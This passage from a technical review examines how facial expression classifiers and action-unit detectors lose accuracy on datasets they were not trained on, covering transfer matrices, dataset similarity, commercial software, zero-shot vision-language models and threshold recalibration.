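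| Trained on | Tested on | POSTER++ | DAN | DMUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | AffectNet | 67 | 62 | 62 |
| AffectNet | RAF-DB | 75 | 65 | 62 |
| AffectNet | ExpW | 54 | 46 | 39 |
| RAF-DB | AffectNet | 49 | 40 | 45 |
| RAF-DB | RAF-DB | 92 | 76 | 80 |
| RAF-DB | ExpW | 52 | 37 | 47 |
| ExpW | AffectNet | 42 | 44 | 48 |
| ExpW | RAF-DB | 77 | 65 | 75 |
| ExpW | ExpW | 73 | 60 | 65 |

POSTER++ trained on RAF-DB scores 92 per cent on RAF-DB, but 49 per cent on AffectNet and 52 per cent on ExpW. Within-dataset scores are also a poor guide to which network will transfer best. When trained on ExpW, POSTER++ scores higher than DAN and DMUE on ExpW but lower than both on AffectNet. When trained on AffectNet, DAN and DMUE both score 62 per cent on AffectNet, but their scores on ExpW differ by seven points.

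Some of the retrained networks perform worse than the originals. Jamróz and colleagues changed some training settings to suit their hardware, mostly the number of images processed at once, and describe the shortfalls as slight and negligible. That is fair for POSTER++, whose published scores are 92.2 per cent on RAF-DB and 67.5 per cent on AffectNet, but hard to accept for DAN and DMUE. Their retrained versions score 76 and 80 per cent on RAF-DB, while the fully supervised scores compiled by Georgiou and colleagues range from 85 to 93 per cent, which suggests that something went wrong in training. The POSTER++ column is therefore the most trustworthy of the three.

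### Separating a hard target from a failure to transfer

The fall from 92 to 49 per cent overstates what POSTER++ loses by moving to AffectNet, because AffectNet is hard even for a network trained on it. Let $a(A,B)$ be the accuracy of a network trained on $A$ and tested on $B$. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$a(A,A)-a(A,B)=\underbrace{a(A,A)-a(B,B)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{a(B,B)-a(A,B)}_{\text{transfer loss}}$$

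When a network trained on RAF-DB is tested on AffectNet, its accuracy falls by 43 points, 25 because AffectNet is harder and 18 because of transfer. A network trained on AffectNet scores 67 per cent on AffectNet and 75 per cent on RAF-DB. It still has a transfer loss of 17 points, about the same as in the other direction, because a network trained on RAF-DB reaches 92 per cent on that dataset.

Comparing a transferred network with one trained on AffectNet also helps separate transfer loss from the effect of noisy labels, a common explanation for low scores on that dataset. If a share $r$ of the correct test labels is replaced with labels drawn uniformly at random from $K$ categories, an accuracy of $a$ becomes $(1-r)a+r/K$. This applies to both networks, so the difference between their accuracies is multiplied by $1-r$. Random noise in the test labels can therefore hide part of a transfer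 loss but cannot create one.

Consistent differences in labelling do not cancel in this way. If AffectNet's annotators label a face as afraid where RAF-DB's annotators would label it as surprised, only the network trained on AffectNet could have learned to do the same. In the POSTER++ results, surprise and fear were among the expressions that the RAF-DB network most often confused on AffectNet. A difference in labelling could explain this, but so could the similar appearance of the two expressions.

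A network trained on the target dataset also learns its class balance. Most ExpW faces are happy or neutral, so a network can gain accuracy by favouring those answers when it is unsure. On ExpW, the POSTER++ networks trained on AffectNet and RAF-DB are 19 and 21 points less accurate than the one trained on ExpW. Their macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the seven categories and so gives rare expressions equal weight, is only 11 points lower, at 0.39 against 0.50. Much of the ExpW-trained network's advantage therefore probably comes from having learned which expressions are common. The same bias lowers accuracy on AffectNet, whose test set has equal numbers of each expression. The ExpW network labelled far too many of those faces neutral, and its accuracy was 42 per cent.

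### Similarity between datasets and the size of the loss

Turnbull and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a much larger network, a vision transformer with 303 million parameters. They cut AffectNet down to about 37,000 images and used FERPlus in place of ExpW. They mainly studied test-time adaptation, but they also report accuracies without it. These are close to the results of Jamróz and colleagues on the dataset pairs that both studies tested. Training on RAF-DB and testing on AffectNet gives 49.49 per cent, against 49 for POSTER++, and the reverse gives 72.16, against 75.

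To calculate the similarity score mentioned earlier, they used a network trained on ordinary photographs to turn each face into a list of features. A Gaussian kernel $k$ then compares two faces. It equals 1 if their features are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. With $x$ and $x'$ standing for random faces from one dataset and $y$ and $y'$ for random faces from the other, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the similarity score $S$ are

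$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],\qquad S=e^{-\mathrm{MMD}}$$

If the kernel value averages 0.500 for two faces from the same dataset and 0.495 for two faces from different datasets, then MMD² is 0.01, MMD is 0.1 and $S$ is 0.905. The score also depends on the kernel width, so 0.90 means little by itself, but the scores can rank pairs of datasets.

Setting the similarity scores beside the transfer losses, in percentage points, gives a surprisingly regular pattern:

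| Source → target | Similarity $S$ | Accuracy | Accuracy if trained on target | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB → FERPlus | 0.938 | 74.54 | 85.15 | 10.6 |
| FERPlus → RAF-DB | 0.938 | 80.96 | 92.87 | 11.9 |
| RAF-DB → AffectNet | 0.915 | 49.49 | 66.17 | 16.7 |
| AffectNet → RAF-DB | 0.915 | 72.16 | 92.87 | 20.7 |
| FERPlus → AffectNet | 0.901 | 41.83 | 66.17 | 24.3 |
| AffectNet → FERPlus | 0.901 | 58.79 | 85.15 | 26.4 |

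The transfer loss grows steadily as the similarity between datasets falls, and it is nearly the same in both directions for each pair, though the accuracies look erratic. Turnbull and colleagues attribute the 41.83 per cent to AffectNet's noisier labels. The table suggests that noise explains why classifiers generally score poorly on AffectNet, but that the further 24-point loss is due more to the differences between AffectNet and FERPlus.

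However, there are only three pairs of datasets, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Datasets with very different photographs may well have different labelling rules too, in which case differences between the photographs would cause only part of the loss that $S$ predicts.

### When more training data makes things worse

A developer who does not know what faces a classifier will meet might train it on every dataset available. Turnbull and colleagues tried this by leaving out one dataset at a time (LODO) and training on the other two together:

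| Target | Better single source | Worse single source | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPlus | RAF-DB, 74.54 | AffectNet, 58.79 | 70.56 |
| RAF-DB | FERPlus, 80.96 | AffectNet, 72.16 | 76.96 |
| AffectNet | RAF-DB, 49.49 | FERPlus, 41.83 | 46.77 |

Adding AffectNet to RAF-DB lowered accuracy on FERPlus by four percentage points, and on all three target datasets, training on both sources gave lower accuracy than training on whichever one worked better alone. This is likely partly because even the reduced AffectNet set had more images than all of RAF-DB, so the network trained on both learned mostly from the less suitable source. Differences in how the datasets label similar faces may also have contributed.

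Pooling still beat the average of the two single sources each time, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who cannot tell which source is better. The similarity score might help identify the better source, since it needs no target labels and would have identified the right one for all three targets.

Pooling datasets for training may help more when each one is small. Gaya-Morey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Manresa-Yee's group with five laboratory datasets, in which training on several together improved results on datasets not used in training. Each of the five contains few people, so adding one brings in many new faces relative to the number already in the training set.

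### Older and larger matrices

In *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias*, Li and Deng (2019) trained simple classifiers on features from a face-recognition network and tested them across seven datasets. Accuracy averaged 63.8 per cent when the training and test data came from the same dataset and 39.4 per cent when they came from different ones. A later round-robin study of twelve datasets found a smaller gap when it trained on several datasets pooled together. In its best setting, accuracy on an unseen dataset averaged 65.6 per cent (range 34.6 to 88.6), compared with 76.4 per cent within a dataset.

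Classifiers have become more accurate since 2019, but their losses on unfamiliar datasets have shrunk less. Li and Deng trained a classifier on RAF-DB and tested it on AffectNet, where it got 38 per cent, 20 points below one trained on AffectNet. For the same transfer, POSTER++ gets 49 per cent, a loss of 18 points. For classifiers trained on AffectNet and tested on RAF-DB, the loss fell from 26 points to 17. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different versions of RAF-DB and different test splits.

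Li and Deng also trained a classifier to name the dataset that a face came from, after aligning all the faces and cropping away most of the background. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. They call differences in cameras, settings and people "capture bias", and differences in how annotators use the categories "category bias". This result is good evidence for capture bias. Their evidence for category bias is the loss of accuracy across datasets, which differences between the images could also cause.

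Gaya-Morey and colleagues built the largest of these matrices, covering 24 datasets with 240 training runs and 5,760 tests. They report F1 and divide each cross-dataset score by the score of networks trained on the target dataset, a ratio they call Paired Similarity. Studio photographs of actors were easy to learn, but training on them was of limited use for other datasets. For example, networks trained on RaFD had an F1 of 0.98 on RaFD and an average of 0.45 on the other 23 datasets. Networks trained on AffectNet scored slightly higher on the other datasets (0.61) than on AffectNet itself (0.56).

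Networks trained on AffectNet beat those trained on the target dataset itself in two cases, MMI and a small web dataset called FE-Test. A target-trained network is therefore not an upper limit on performance when the target has few training images, and the transfer loss defined above can be negative. Some of AffectNet's success may be spurious. Several web datasets draw on the same search engines, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues warn that the same photograph may appear in more than one of them, so a network could be tested on photographs it was trained on.

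### Commercial software

People who buy expression-recognition software usually use it on faces that its developers never saw. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026), from University College London, tested one commercial product, AFFDEX 1.0, on video from five databases of spontaneous expressions, including BP4D and DISFA. The researchers chose ten clips for each of five emotions from each database, 250 in total, split evenly between men and women. They left out anger because the databases had too few examples. For each clip, they averaged AFFDEX's score for each emotion over all frames and counted the emotion with the highest average as its answer.

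AFFDEX classified 34.4 per cent of the clips correctly, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Almost all of this advantage came from happiness, where it was right 94 per cent of the time. It recognised 24 per cent each of the surprised and disgusted clips, 16 per cent of the frightened ones and 14 per cent of the sad ones. Those four average 19.5 per cent, no better than guessing. AFFDEX also labelled as happy 85 of the 200 clips showing other emotions, so only 36 per cent of its "happiness" answers were correct.

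The researchers then examined how AFFDEX's happiness score depended on its action-unit scores and found that AU12, the lip-corner pull, had by far the largest influence. But people smile for many reasons, including embarrassment and nerves. The databases mostly used films and tasks designed to produce a particular emotion, so a person who grinned during a frightening task may be labeled afraid, and a classifier that correctly reported the grin would be marked wrong. Without human ratings of the same clips, it is hard to tell how many errors are of this kind. Averaging over clips as long as two minutes could also hide a brief look of surprise. The version tested was older than AFFDEX 2.0, which came out in 2023.

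Another commercial product did poorly even on acted expressions, which avoid the problem of the smile during a frightening task. *Zero-Shot Evaluation of Commercial Software* (Salas Cáceres, Lorenzo Navarro and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a 2025 conference) tested FaceReader 9 on RAVDESS and CREMA-D. Its accuracy was close to chance on the harder of the two. Freely available classifiers trained on general collections of still images did markedly better on the same videos, so a system could do better without having been trained on them. A video model trained on the two datasets did better still. The actors in both datasets are talking, which moves the mouth in ways unrelated to the expression and may have contributed to FaceReader's errors.

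### General vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Users can ask it which of seven expressions a face shows without training it on any expression dataset (zero-shot use). *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 images from the test sets of RAF-DB, FERPlus, AffectNet and SFEW, a set of film stills. Each prompt listed the permitted answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 61.6 per cent overall.

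That is about as good as a specialised classifier trained on a different dataset. The next table puts the highest score of any of the 20 models beside the single-source results of Turnbull and colleagues, all in per cent:

| Test images | Classifier trained on another dataset | Best of 20 general models | Classifier trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 72–81 | 79 | 93 |
| FERPlus | 59–75 | 72 | 85 |
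| AffectNet | 42–49 | 51 | 66 |

The comparison is inexact because picking the best of 20 models after seeing their scores favours the general models, while including contempt, which most of them almost never recognised, lowers their scores. The 2025 paper *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* reports a similar result. Methods trained on RAF-DB scored between 43 and 52 per cent on AffectNet, and a zero-shot model scored 52 per cent.

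The same model can score very differently in different studies. Zhang and colleagues report 22.9 per cent for GPT-4o on RAF-DB, while *Facial-R1* (2025) reports 62.7. In the lower result, GPT-4o answered "neutral" for most blurry faces. Its 12.7 per cent on AffectNet is almost the same as a model would get by always answering "neutral", since each of the eight expressions makes up an eighth of the test set. The 40-point gap on RAF-DB probably reflects the prompt or how each study supplied the images more than the model's ability to read faces. Little testing of this kind has been published for newer commercial models. AIMultiple's *affective computing* page gives 67 to 69 per cent for two of them in 2026, but it used only 70 images, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

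The models may also have seen these datasets during training. *Reading Smiles* (2025), which found that GPT-4o and some smaller models matched or beat a specialised classifier on AffectNet, warns that AffectNet may have been in their training data. Zhang and colleagues used only test images to prevent leakage, but developers who collect training data from the web may not exclude test images. The photographs in AffectNet and RAF-DB originally came from the web, and Gaya-Morey and colleagues found a labelled copy of RAF-DB on a public download site. A model gains less from seeing a photograph alone than from seeing it with its label. Given scores near 50 per cent on AffectNet, the models are unlikely to have memorised its labels wholesale, but exposure could still have improved their scores by a smaller amount.

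Some specialised vision-language models are known to have been trained on the datasets used to test them. *TAG* (2026) presents a cross-dataset test in which extra training on RAF-DB raised accuracy by 1.3 points on FERPlus and 1.5 on AffectNet, but the model had already been trained on all three datasets. The result shows that the extra training did not reduce accuracy on the other two datasets, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform on new ones.

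The most informative comparison tests one model with and without training on the target dataset. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on 11,697 video clips from the DFEW dataset. It scored 58.1 per cent zero-shot and 75.4 per cent after training on other DFEW clips. This 17-point gap is close to what POSTER++ loses when it is trained on AffectNet and tested on RAF-DB, or the reverse.

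Ten annotators had labelled each clip, so Pandey and colleagues could check whether the zero-shot model's errors matched a minority vote. On clips where the annotators disagreed, 61.7 per cent of its wrong answers did. Some would match anyway because the model often confuses the same two emotions. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among clips with the same majority label and the same number of majority votes, and the figure fell to 43.1 per cent. The model's errors therefore partly reflect what people saw in the particular clip.

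After training on DFEW, answers that only a minority of annotators had given fell from 21.9 to 15.7 per cent of all clips, and answers that no annotator had given (including a few missing outputs) fell from 20.0 to 8.9 per cent. The first drop accounts for roughly a third of the 17-point gain and the second for two thirds. Ambiguous faces cannot explain the whole gap between the zero-shot and trained models, because the gap remains on clips where all ten annotators agreed. Averaged across emotions, the zero-shot model recognised 67 per cent of those clips and the trained model 82 per cent.

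## Action-unit detectors tested on new datasets

An expression classifier picks the highest of seven scores, so its prediction doesn't change if a camera that produces darker images lowers them all by the same amount. An action-unit detector compares about a dozen separate probabilities with a threshold, so the same darkening could remove from its output every action unit that was only just above the threshold.

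Differences in base rates also make it harder to move a detector between datasets, because they are large and do not all run in the same direction. Hinduja and colleagues counted AU7, which tightens the eyelids, in 66 per cent of frames in BP4D+, 37 per cent in GFT and 7 per cent in UNBC. AU24, which presses the lips together, is three times as common in GFT as in BP4D+. A developer who moves a detector from BP4D+ to GFT would therefore need to make it report AU7 less readily and AU24 more readily.

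Detectors also have few people to learn from, since BP4D, BP4D+, DISFA, GFT and UNBC together contain at most 329. If the three or four people in a dataset who often lower their brows also have heavy brows, a detector can easily confuse heavy brows with lowered ones, and it will make that mistake on new faces.

### Deep and shallow detectors on four databases

In *Cross-domain AU Detection*, Onal Ertugrul, Cohn and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional neural networks and support vector machines, an older "shallow" method, on an expanded version of BP4D+ and on GFT. Both kinds of detector did worse when tested on the database they had not been trained on, often falling below the level the researchers considered necessary for behavioural research. The losses were larger for GFT than for the expanded BP4D+, and larger for the shallow detector.

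*Crossing Domains for AU Coding* (Onal Ertugrul, Cohn and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, added DISFA and UNBC. With four databases, the neural network lost most of its advantage, and the two methods generally performed about equally well, with the network slightly ahead on average. Performance fell in most transfers, though not all. Since two such different methods lost about as much, the cause is more likely to be the data than the choice of model.

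They also made occlusion sensitivity maps, which show which parts of the face a detector relies on. The tester covers a small patch of the face, records how much the output changes, and repeats this for other patches. For AU12, the lip-corner pull, the output should depend mostly on the area around the mouth. The maps were more diffuse when the detector was tested on a new database than on the one it had been trained on. This suggests that some of the loss comes from the features themselves, which changing the threshold would not fix. The maps cannot show how much of the loss this explains, or which difference between the databases causes it, because the four databases differ in head pose, video resolution, participants and base rates all at once.

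### Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth

Hinduja and colleagues' repeated splits of BP4D+ showed how much F1 depends on which people are in the test set. They propose leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing as an alternative, as Turnbull and colleagues did for expressions. Hinduja and colleagues train on four of the five datasets and test on the fifth, for each dataset in turn. Nothing from the held-out dataset may influence the training, the settings or the threshold. Because the test set is a complete dataset, nobody has to decide which people go into which fold.

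The detector starts with a ResNet50, a standard image network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, which turns the face into a grid of features. A separate attention module for each action unit learns which cells of the grid to rely on, so the module for AU4 can use mainly the brows and the one for AU12 mainly the mouth. During training, MixStyle alters the overall statistics of the features to imitate a change of dataset. A final layer produces a probability for each action unit, and the detector reports every unit with a probability above 0.5, using the same threshold for every test dataset.

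Hinduja and colleagues' F1 scores on the held-out datasets vary widely. A dash means the unit has no score.

| Action unit | BP4D | BP4D+ | DISFA | GFT | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU1, inner brows raised | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.22 | – |
| AU4, brows lowered | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| AU6, cheeks raised | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| AU7, eyelids tightened | 0.80 | 0.85 | – | 0.56 | 0.22 |
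| AU10, upper lip raised | 0.85 | 0.89 | – | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| AU12, lip corners pulled | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| AU14, dimpler | 0.69 | 0.67 | – | 0.08 | – |
| AU23, lips tightened | 0.51 | 0.51 | – | 0.18 | – |
| AU24, lips pressed | 0.24 | 0.33 | – | 0.15 | – |

Hinduja and colleagues measured the loss by subtracting the detector's score on the pooled source datasets from its score on the held-out one. To check whether each difference could be due to the particular people in the data, they drew people at random with replacement 1,000 times for each transfer and recalculated the difference each time. They counted a change as significant if the middle 95 per cent of the results excluded zero.

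"Domain sensitivity" is the percentage of transfers in which a metric changes significantly. For AU12, the domain sensitivity of F1 is 80 per cent.

| Action unit | Mean change in F1 | Mean change in AUC | Domain sensitivity, F1 | Domain sensitivity, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU10 | −0.472 | −0.071 | 100% | 50% |
| AU7 | −0.386 | −0.027 | 100% | 67% |
| AU14 | −0.307 | −0.119 | 67% | 67% |
| AU4 | −0.198 | −0.028 | 67% | 0% |
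| AU6 | −0.172 | −0.028 | 100% | 60% |
| AU12 | −0.167 | −0.044 | 80% | 40% |
| AU17, chin raised | −0.147 | −0.042 | 100% | 0% |
| AU24 | +0.090 | +0.048 | 0% | 0% |

Domain sensitivity does not measure the size of a change. The AUC for AU1 fell by 0.065 on average, more than twice as much as for AU7, but AU1's domain sensitivity was only half that of AU7. Domain sensitivity also depends on the number of people in a dataset. UNBC has 25 and DISFA has 27, so even a considerable loss on either may not count as significant.

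### Why F1 falls so much further than AUC

AUC does not depend on a threshold. A large loss in F1 with a small loss in AUC therefore means that the detector still gives higher probabilities to frames with the action unit than to frames without it, but 0.5 is no longer a good threshold. Hinduja and colleagues draw this conclusion and call the best threshold "highly domain-dependent".

An earlier comparison of ready-made detectors also found that their ability to rank faces with an action unit above faces without it carries over to new datasets to some extent. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems for Analyzing Cross-Domain Facial Expression* tested FaceReader, OpenFace and AFAR on three databases, including GFT and a collection of YouTube videos. All three systems had AUCs above chance, which is a low bar, and the two open-source systems did better than FaceReader.

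A small drop in AUC can also mean a large proportional increase in ranking errors. Within BP4D+, a ResNet50 had an AUC of 0.937 for AU10, so it ranked 6.3 per cent of pairs of positive and negative examples wrongly. A drop of 0.071 would more than double this, to 13.4 per cent.

The threshold is also not the only reason that F1 falls. It also falls when an action unit becomes rarer, even with the best possible threshold. AU6 in UNBC gives an idea of the size of this effect. The detector had an AUC of 0.837 there and an F1 of 0.419. Suppose that its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for frames with AU6 and one for frames without. The distance $d$ between their centres, in standard deviations, follows from the AUC:

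$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and an AUC of 0.837 gives $d = 1.39$. A detector with its threshold $c$ standard deviations above the centre of the "absent" curve detects a share $t=\Phi(d-c)$ of the frames with AU6 and raises false alarms in a share $f=\Phi(-c)$ of the others. Putting these into the F1 formula and trying every $c$ gives the highest F1 that this ranking allows. This maximum is about 0.77 when AU6 is present in half of the frames, as in BP4D+, and about 0.47 when it is present in 11.5 per cent, as in UNBC.

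The actual F1 for AU6 in UNBC was 0.42. Of the difference between 0.77 and 0.42, about 0.30 comes from AU6 being rarer and only about 0.05 from the threshold. This split assumes the scores follow bell curves. Real scores are messier, but the rough proportions probably hold.

GFT provides better evidence of a badly placed threshold. AU23 is present in 23.4 per cent of its frames, so a detector that reported AU23 in every frame would have an F1 of 0.38. The LODO detector's F1 was 0.18. If at least 23.4 per cent of its AU23 reports were correct, as they would be by guessing, it found no more than 15 per cent of the frames with AU23. It also scored below an always-yes detector for AU17 and AU24. The threshold was too high for these units and almost certainly too low for AU10 in UNBC.

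### What recalibration could and could not repair

Recalibration means adjusting a detector's probabilities or thresholds to a new dataset without retraining its features. The most direct method is to have coders label some of the new frames, then choose the threshold for each action unit that works best on them. For AU23 in GFT, this could more than double F1, since even reporting the unit in every frame would do so. Hinduja and colleagues deliberately ruled out such adjustments, so their experiment does not show how much recalibration would help in practice.

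Rare action units are difficult to recalibrate this way. A random sample of 1,000 frames from UNBC would contain about 11 with AU10, quite possibly all from one or two people. A threshold chosen on so few examples may fit only those people. To find out whether the new threshold helps, the tester would also have to choose it on some people and measure F1 on others.

Without labels, a developer can use the base-rate correction described earlier, but this requires an estimate of the new base rate. If the detector reports an action unit in a share $r$ of the new frames, and its detection rate $t$ and false-alarm rate $f$ are the same as before, then $r=\pi t+(1-\pi)f$, and so

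$$\pi=\frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

When the action unit is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimated base rate. With $t=0.8$, $f=0.1$ and a true base rate of 1.1 per cent, the detector reports the unit in 10.8 per cent of frames and the formula recovers the true base rate. If the false-alarm rate on the new dataset is 12 per cent and the developer still assumes 10, the estimate is 3.9 per cent, more than three times the true rate. False-alarm rates are likely to change when the faces, cameras and head poses change.

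Even with the best threshold for a new dataset, a detector can perform poorly. AU10 is present in roughly half of the frames in the datasets used to train the detector for UNBC, but in only 1.1 per cent of UNBC's own frames. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 would have an F1 of about 0.07 on UNBC at a threshold of 0.5. The best threshold, about 0.90, would raise the F1 to 0.19, but most of the detector's AU10 detections would probably still be wrong.

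Adjusting a shared threshold cannot recover lost AUC either, such as the average loss of 0.119 for AU14 (dimpler). If the detector always gives one person high AU4 scores because of a heavy brow, a shared threshold will not correct this. A separate threshold for each person might, but it requires some footage of that person at rest.

Differences in labelling can be partly corrected. DISFA grades each action unit from 0 to 5, and researchers who need yes-or-no labels commonly count only grades of 2 and above as present. A detector that correctly reports a very faint smile is then marked wrong. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce this mismatch, because fainter movements usually get lower probabilities. The label cut-off also changes the base rate. Hinduja and colleagues list AU12 as present in 23.5 per cent of DISFA's frames, while *Learning Contrastive Feature Representations for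 Facial Action Unit Detection* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which uses a cut-off of 2, gives 13.2 per cent for its training data. A lower cut-off in the first study would explain the difference.

### How much the LODO results can support

The experiment used one detector, trained once for each held-out dataset. Resampling the test subjects shows how much the result depends on them, but not how much it would change with retraining or a different network. Each action unit has at most five transfers, and often only three or four, so a domain sensitivity of 67 per cent can mean two transfers out of three.

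BP4D and its extension BP4D+ also share similar tasks and equipment, and when either is held out, the other is still in the training pool. The detector's F1 averaged 0.57 over twelve action units on BP4D+, only 0.03 below the ResNet50 that Hinduja and colleagues had trained on BP4D+ itself. On GFT, which has no closely related dataset in the pool, it averaged 0.33. Shang and colleagues got 0.598 on BP4D+ after training on BP4D alone, nearly the same as the ResNet50's 0.602. Holding out BP4D or BP4D+ therefore tests a detector on new people more than on a new kind of recording, and GFT, DISFA and UNBC are more demanding tests.

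Some of the published averages are also inconsistent. The detector's F1 for AU10 averages 0.574 on the four held-out datasets that label it. The reported average drop from the source datasets is 0.472, which implies a source average of 1.046, but F1 cannot exceed 1. The average drop must therefore cover fewer transfers than the table of scores. Averaging over GFT and UNBC alone would give a plausible source score of 0.75 and would also fit the domain sensitivity of 50 per cent for AUC. The 0.472 drop, the most striking result in the study, would then describe only the two hardest transfers.

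Other units show similar signs. Four datasets label AU1, AU2 and AU7, and all five label AU4, but the domain sensitivities for these units include values of 33 and 67 per cent, which are impossible with four or five transfers. Hinduja and colleagues list completing all LODO folds as future work, which may explain the gaps. It is also unclear whether they measured the source scores on people the detector had been trained on. If they did, part of each loss is ordinary overfitting, which would also appear on new people from the same dataset.

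Two papers give conflicting base rates for AU14 in GFT. Hinduja and colleagues list it as present in 52.6 per cent of the dataset's frames, while Shang and colleagues give 3.1 per cent for the 108,000 frames of the training part. Even if AU14 were present in every remaining frame, the total would be only 39 per cent. Detectors trained on GFT have F1 scores for AU14 between almost zero and 0.56. If AU14 were present in 52.6 per cent of frames, a detector that always reported it would score 0.69, higher than any of them, so the lower base rate is more believable. If that rate is right, the LODO detector scored 0.08 because it reported a rare action unit far too often, not because it missed a common one.

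These problems affect the averages more than the main finding. They do not affect the F1 scores for the individual held-out datasets, and the scores on GFT and UNBC differ greatly from those on BP4D and BP4D+.

### Transfer between BP4D and GFT

Tests with one source dataset and one target dataset are more common than LODO tests, and they include scores for detectors trained on the target. In *Beyond Overfitting*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested eight such pairs as a baseline for their own method. The table gives F1 for their unadapted detector, averaged over the action units that both datasets label (ten for GFT and five for DISFA).

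| Source → target | Trained on source | Trained on target | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D → GFT | 0.369 | 0.544 | 0.175 |
| BP4D+ → GFT | 0.377 | 0.544 | 0.167 |
| GFT → BP4D | 0.474 | 0.598 | 0.124 |
| GFT → BP4D+ | 0.412 | 0.575 | 0.163 |
| BP4D → DISFA | 0.439 | 0.570 | 0.131 |
| BP4D+ → DISFA | 0.427 | 0.570 | 0.143 |
| DISFA → BP4D | 0.570 | 0.664 | 0.094 |
| DISFA → BP4D+ | 0.452 | 0.571 | 0.119 |

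BP4D+ has more than three times as many people as BP4D, but detectors trained on it did hardly any better on GFT and slightly worse on DISFA. Adding more people recorded in much the same way seems to help little. This fits an earlier suggestion by Onal Ertugrul and colleagues that detectors need more varied recordings.

Pooling varied datasets did not clearly help either. On the ten action units that Li and colleagues used for GFT, the LODO detector averaged 0.31, although its training pool included both BP4D and BP4D+. Li and colleagues got 0.37 with BP4D alone, and Shang and colleagues got 0.45. The comparison is loose because the networks and test people differ. Some of the largest gaps were on AU23 and AU24, which the LODO detector reported too rarely, so a better threshold might close much of the difference. On the five units shared with DISFA, the LODO detector scored 0.51, compared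 with 0.44 for BP4D alone.

Researchers have offered several explanations for these losses but have mostly not tested them. *Facial Action Unit Detection by Adaptively Constraining Self-Attention and Causally Deconfounding Sample* (2024) attributes its losses between BP4D and GFT to a "large domain gap", which only restates the result. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Generalizable and Fair Facial Action Unit Detection* (2024) suspects GFT's poorer video quality. That could explain why even detectors trained on GFT do worse there than on BP4D, but this difference in difficulty is separate from the transfer loss. *AUFormer* (2024) proposes that BP4D's high base rates led its detector to learn features specific to that dataset, which transferred poorly to DISFA. A simpler possibility is that the features transferred well but the detector predicted too many action units because it was trained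 on faces that show them often. Reporting AUC alongside F1 would help distinguish these two explanations.

*ActFER* (2026) describes a vision-language model that zooms in on parts of the face before answering, and reports a high average F1 of 0.582 on eight action units in DISFA without training on that dataset. To save time, the researchers kept at most five frames with the same action-unit label for each person. This removes most of the long stretches in which a face shows nothing, which raises the base rates of rare action units and therefore F1. The detector in *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026), trained only on BP4D, scored 0.465 on DISFA, but on five action units, so comparing the two scores reveals little about which system transfers better.

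Published results conflict on transfer from GFT to BP4D. Shang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.407 for their GFT-trained detector, compared with 0.649 on the same ten units for their BP4D-trained detector. This loss of 0.24 is twice what Li and colleagues found, and the two studies disagree most on the units that are normally easiest to detect. For AU6, Shang and colleagues report 0.187 and Li and colleagues report 0.698, while a detector that always predicted AU6 was present would score 0.63. For AU24, which is normally hard to detect, Shang and colleagues' GFT-trained detector scored 0.629 on BP4D, higher than the 0.580 of their BP4D-trained detector.

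A change of faces alone seems unlikely to produce this pattern, since AU6 transfers well in the opposite direction and in the LODO test. The 2024 paper that cites a "large domain gap" as the cause reports a detector with an equally odd profile, scoring 0.246 for AU6. The two groups may have prepared the data in the same way, or a mix-up in the order of the action units may have affected both. Until somebody repeats the test with published code, Li and colleagues' estimate of 0.12 is safer for this direction. In the other direction, from BP4D to GFT, the two studies agree closely, with losses of 0.175 and 0.178.

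## Lighting, head pose, image quality and covered faces

Cross-dataset tests usually change the lighting, head pose, image quality and people all at once. Shao, Cai and colleagues (2019) note in *Unconstrained Facial Action Unit Detection via Latent Feature Domain* that pose, illumination, occlusion and image quality all vary in web photographs, and that action units are often entangled with pose. For example, if people throw their heads back when they laugh, a detector can learn the tilt along with the smile.

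When a tester changes one condition on the same faces, the resulting loss comes from both missing information and unfamiliarity. A mask, for example, hides the mouth, and a network trained without masked faces may also process the cloth as skin. Training a second network on masked faces separates the two parts, because it reduces the unfamiliarity without recovering the hidden information. This is the same split into difficulty and transfer loss used in the tests between datasets, but it is cleaner here because the people and their labels stay the same.

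### Light from one direction

A wrinkle is a shallow groove, visible because one of its walls is brighter than the other. The brightness of matt skin is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the skin. Suppose the two walls tilt by an angle $\delta$ in opposite directions, and the light arrives at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, measured across the groove. The difference in brightness between the walls, divided by their sum, is then

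$$\frac{\cos(\theta-\delta)-\cos(\theta+\delta)}{\cos(\theta-\delta)+\cos(\theta+\delta)}=\tan\theta\,\tan\delta$$

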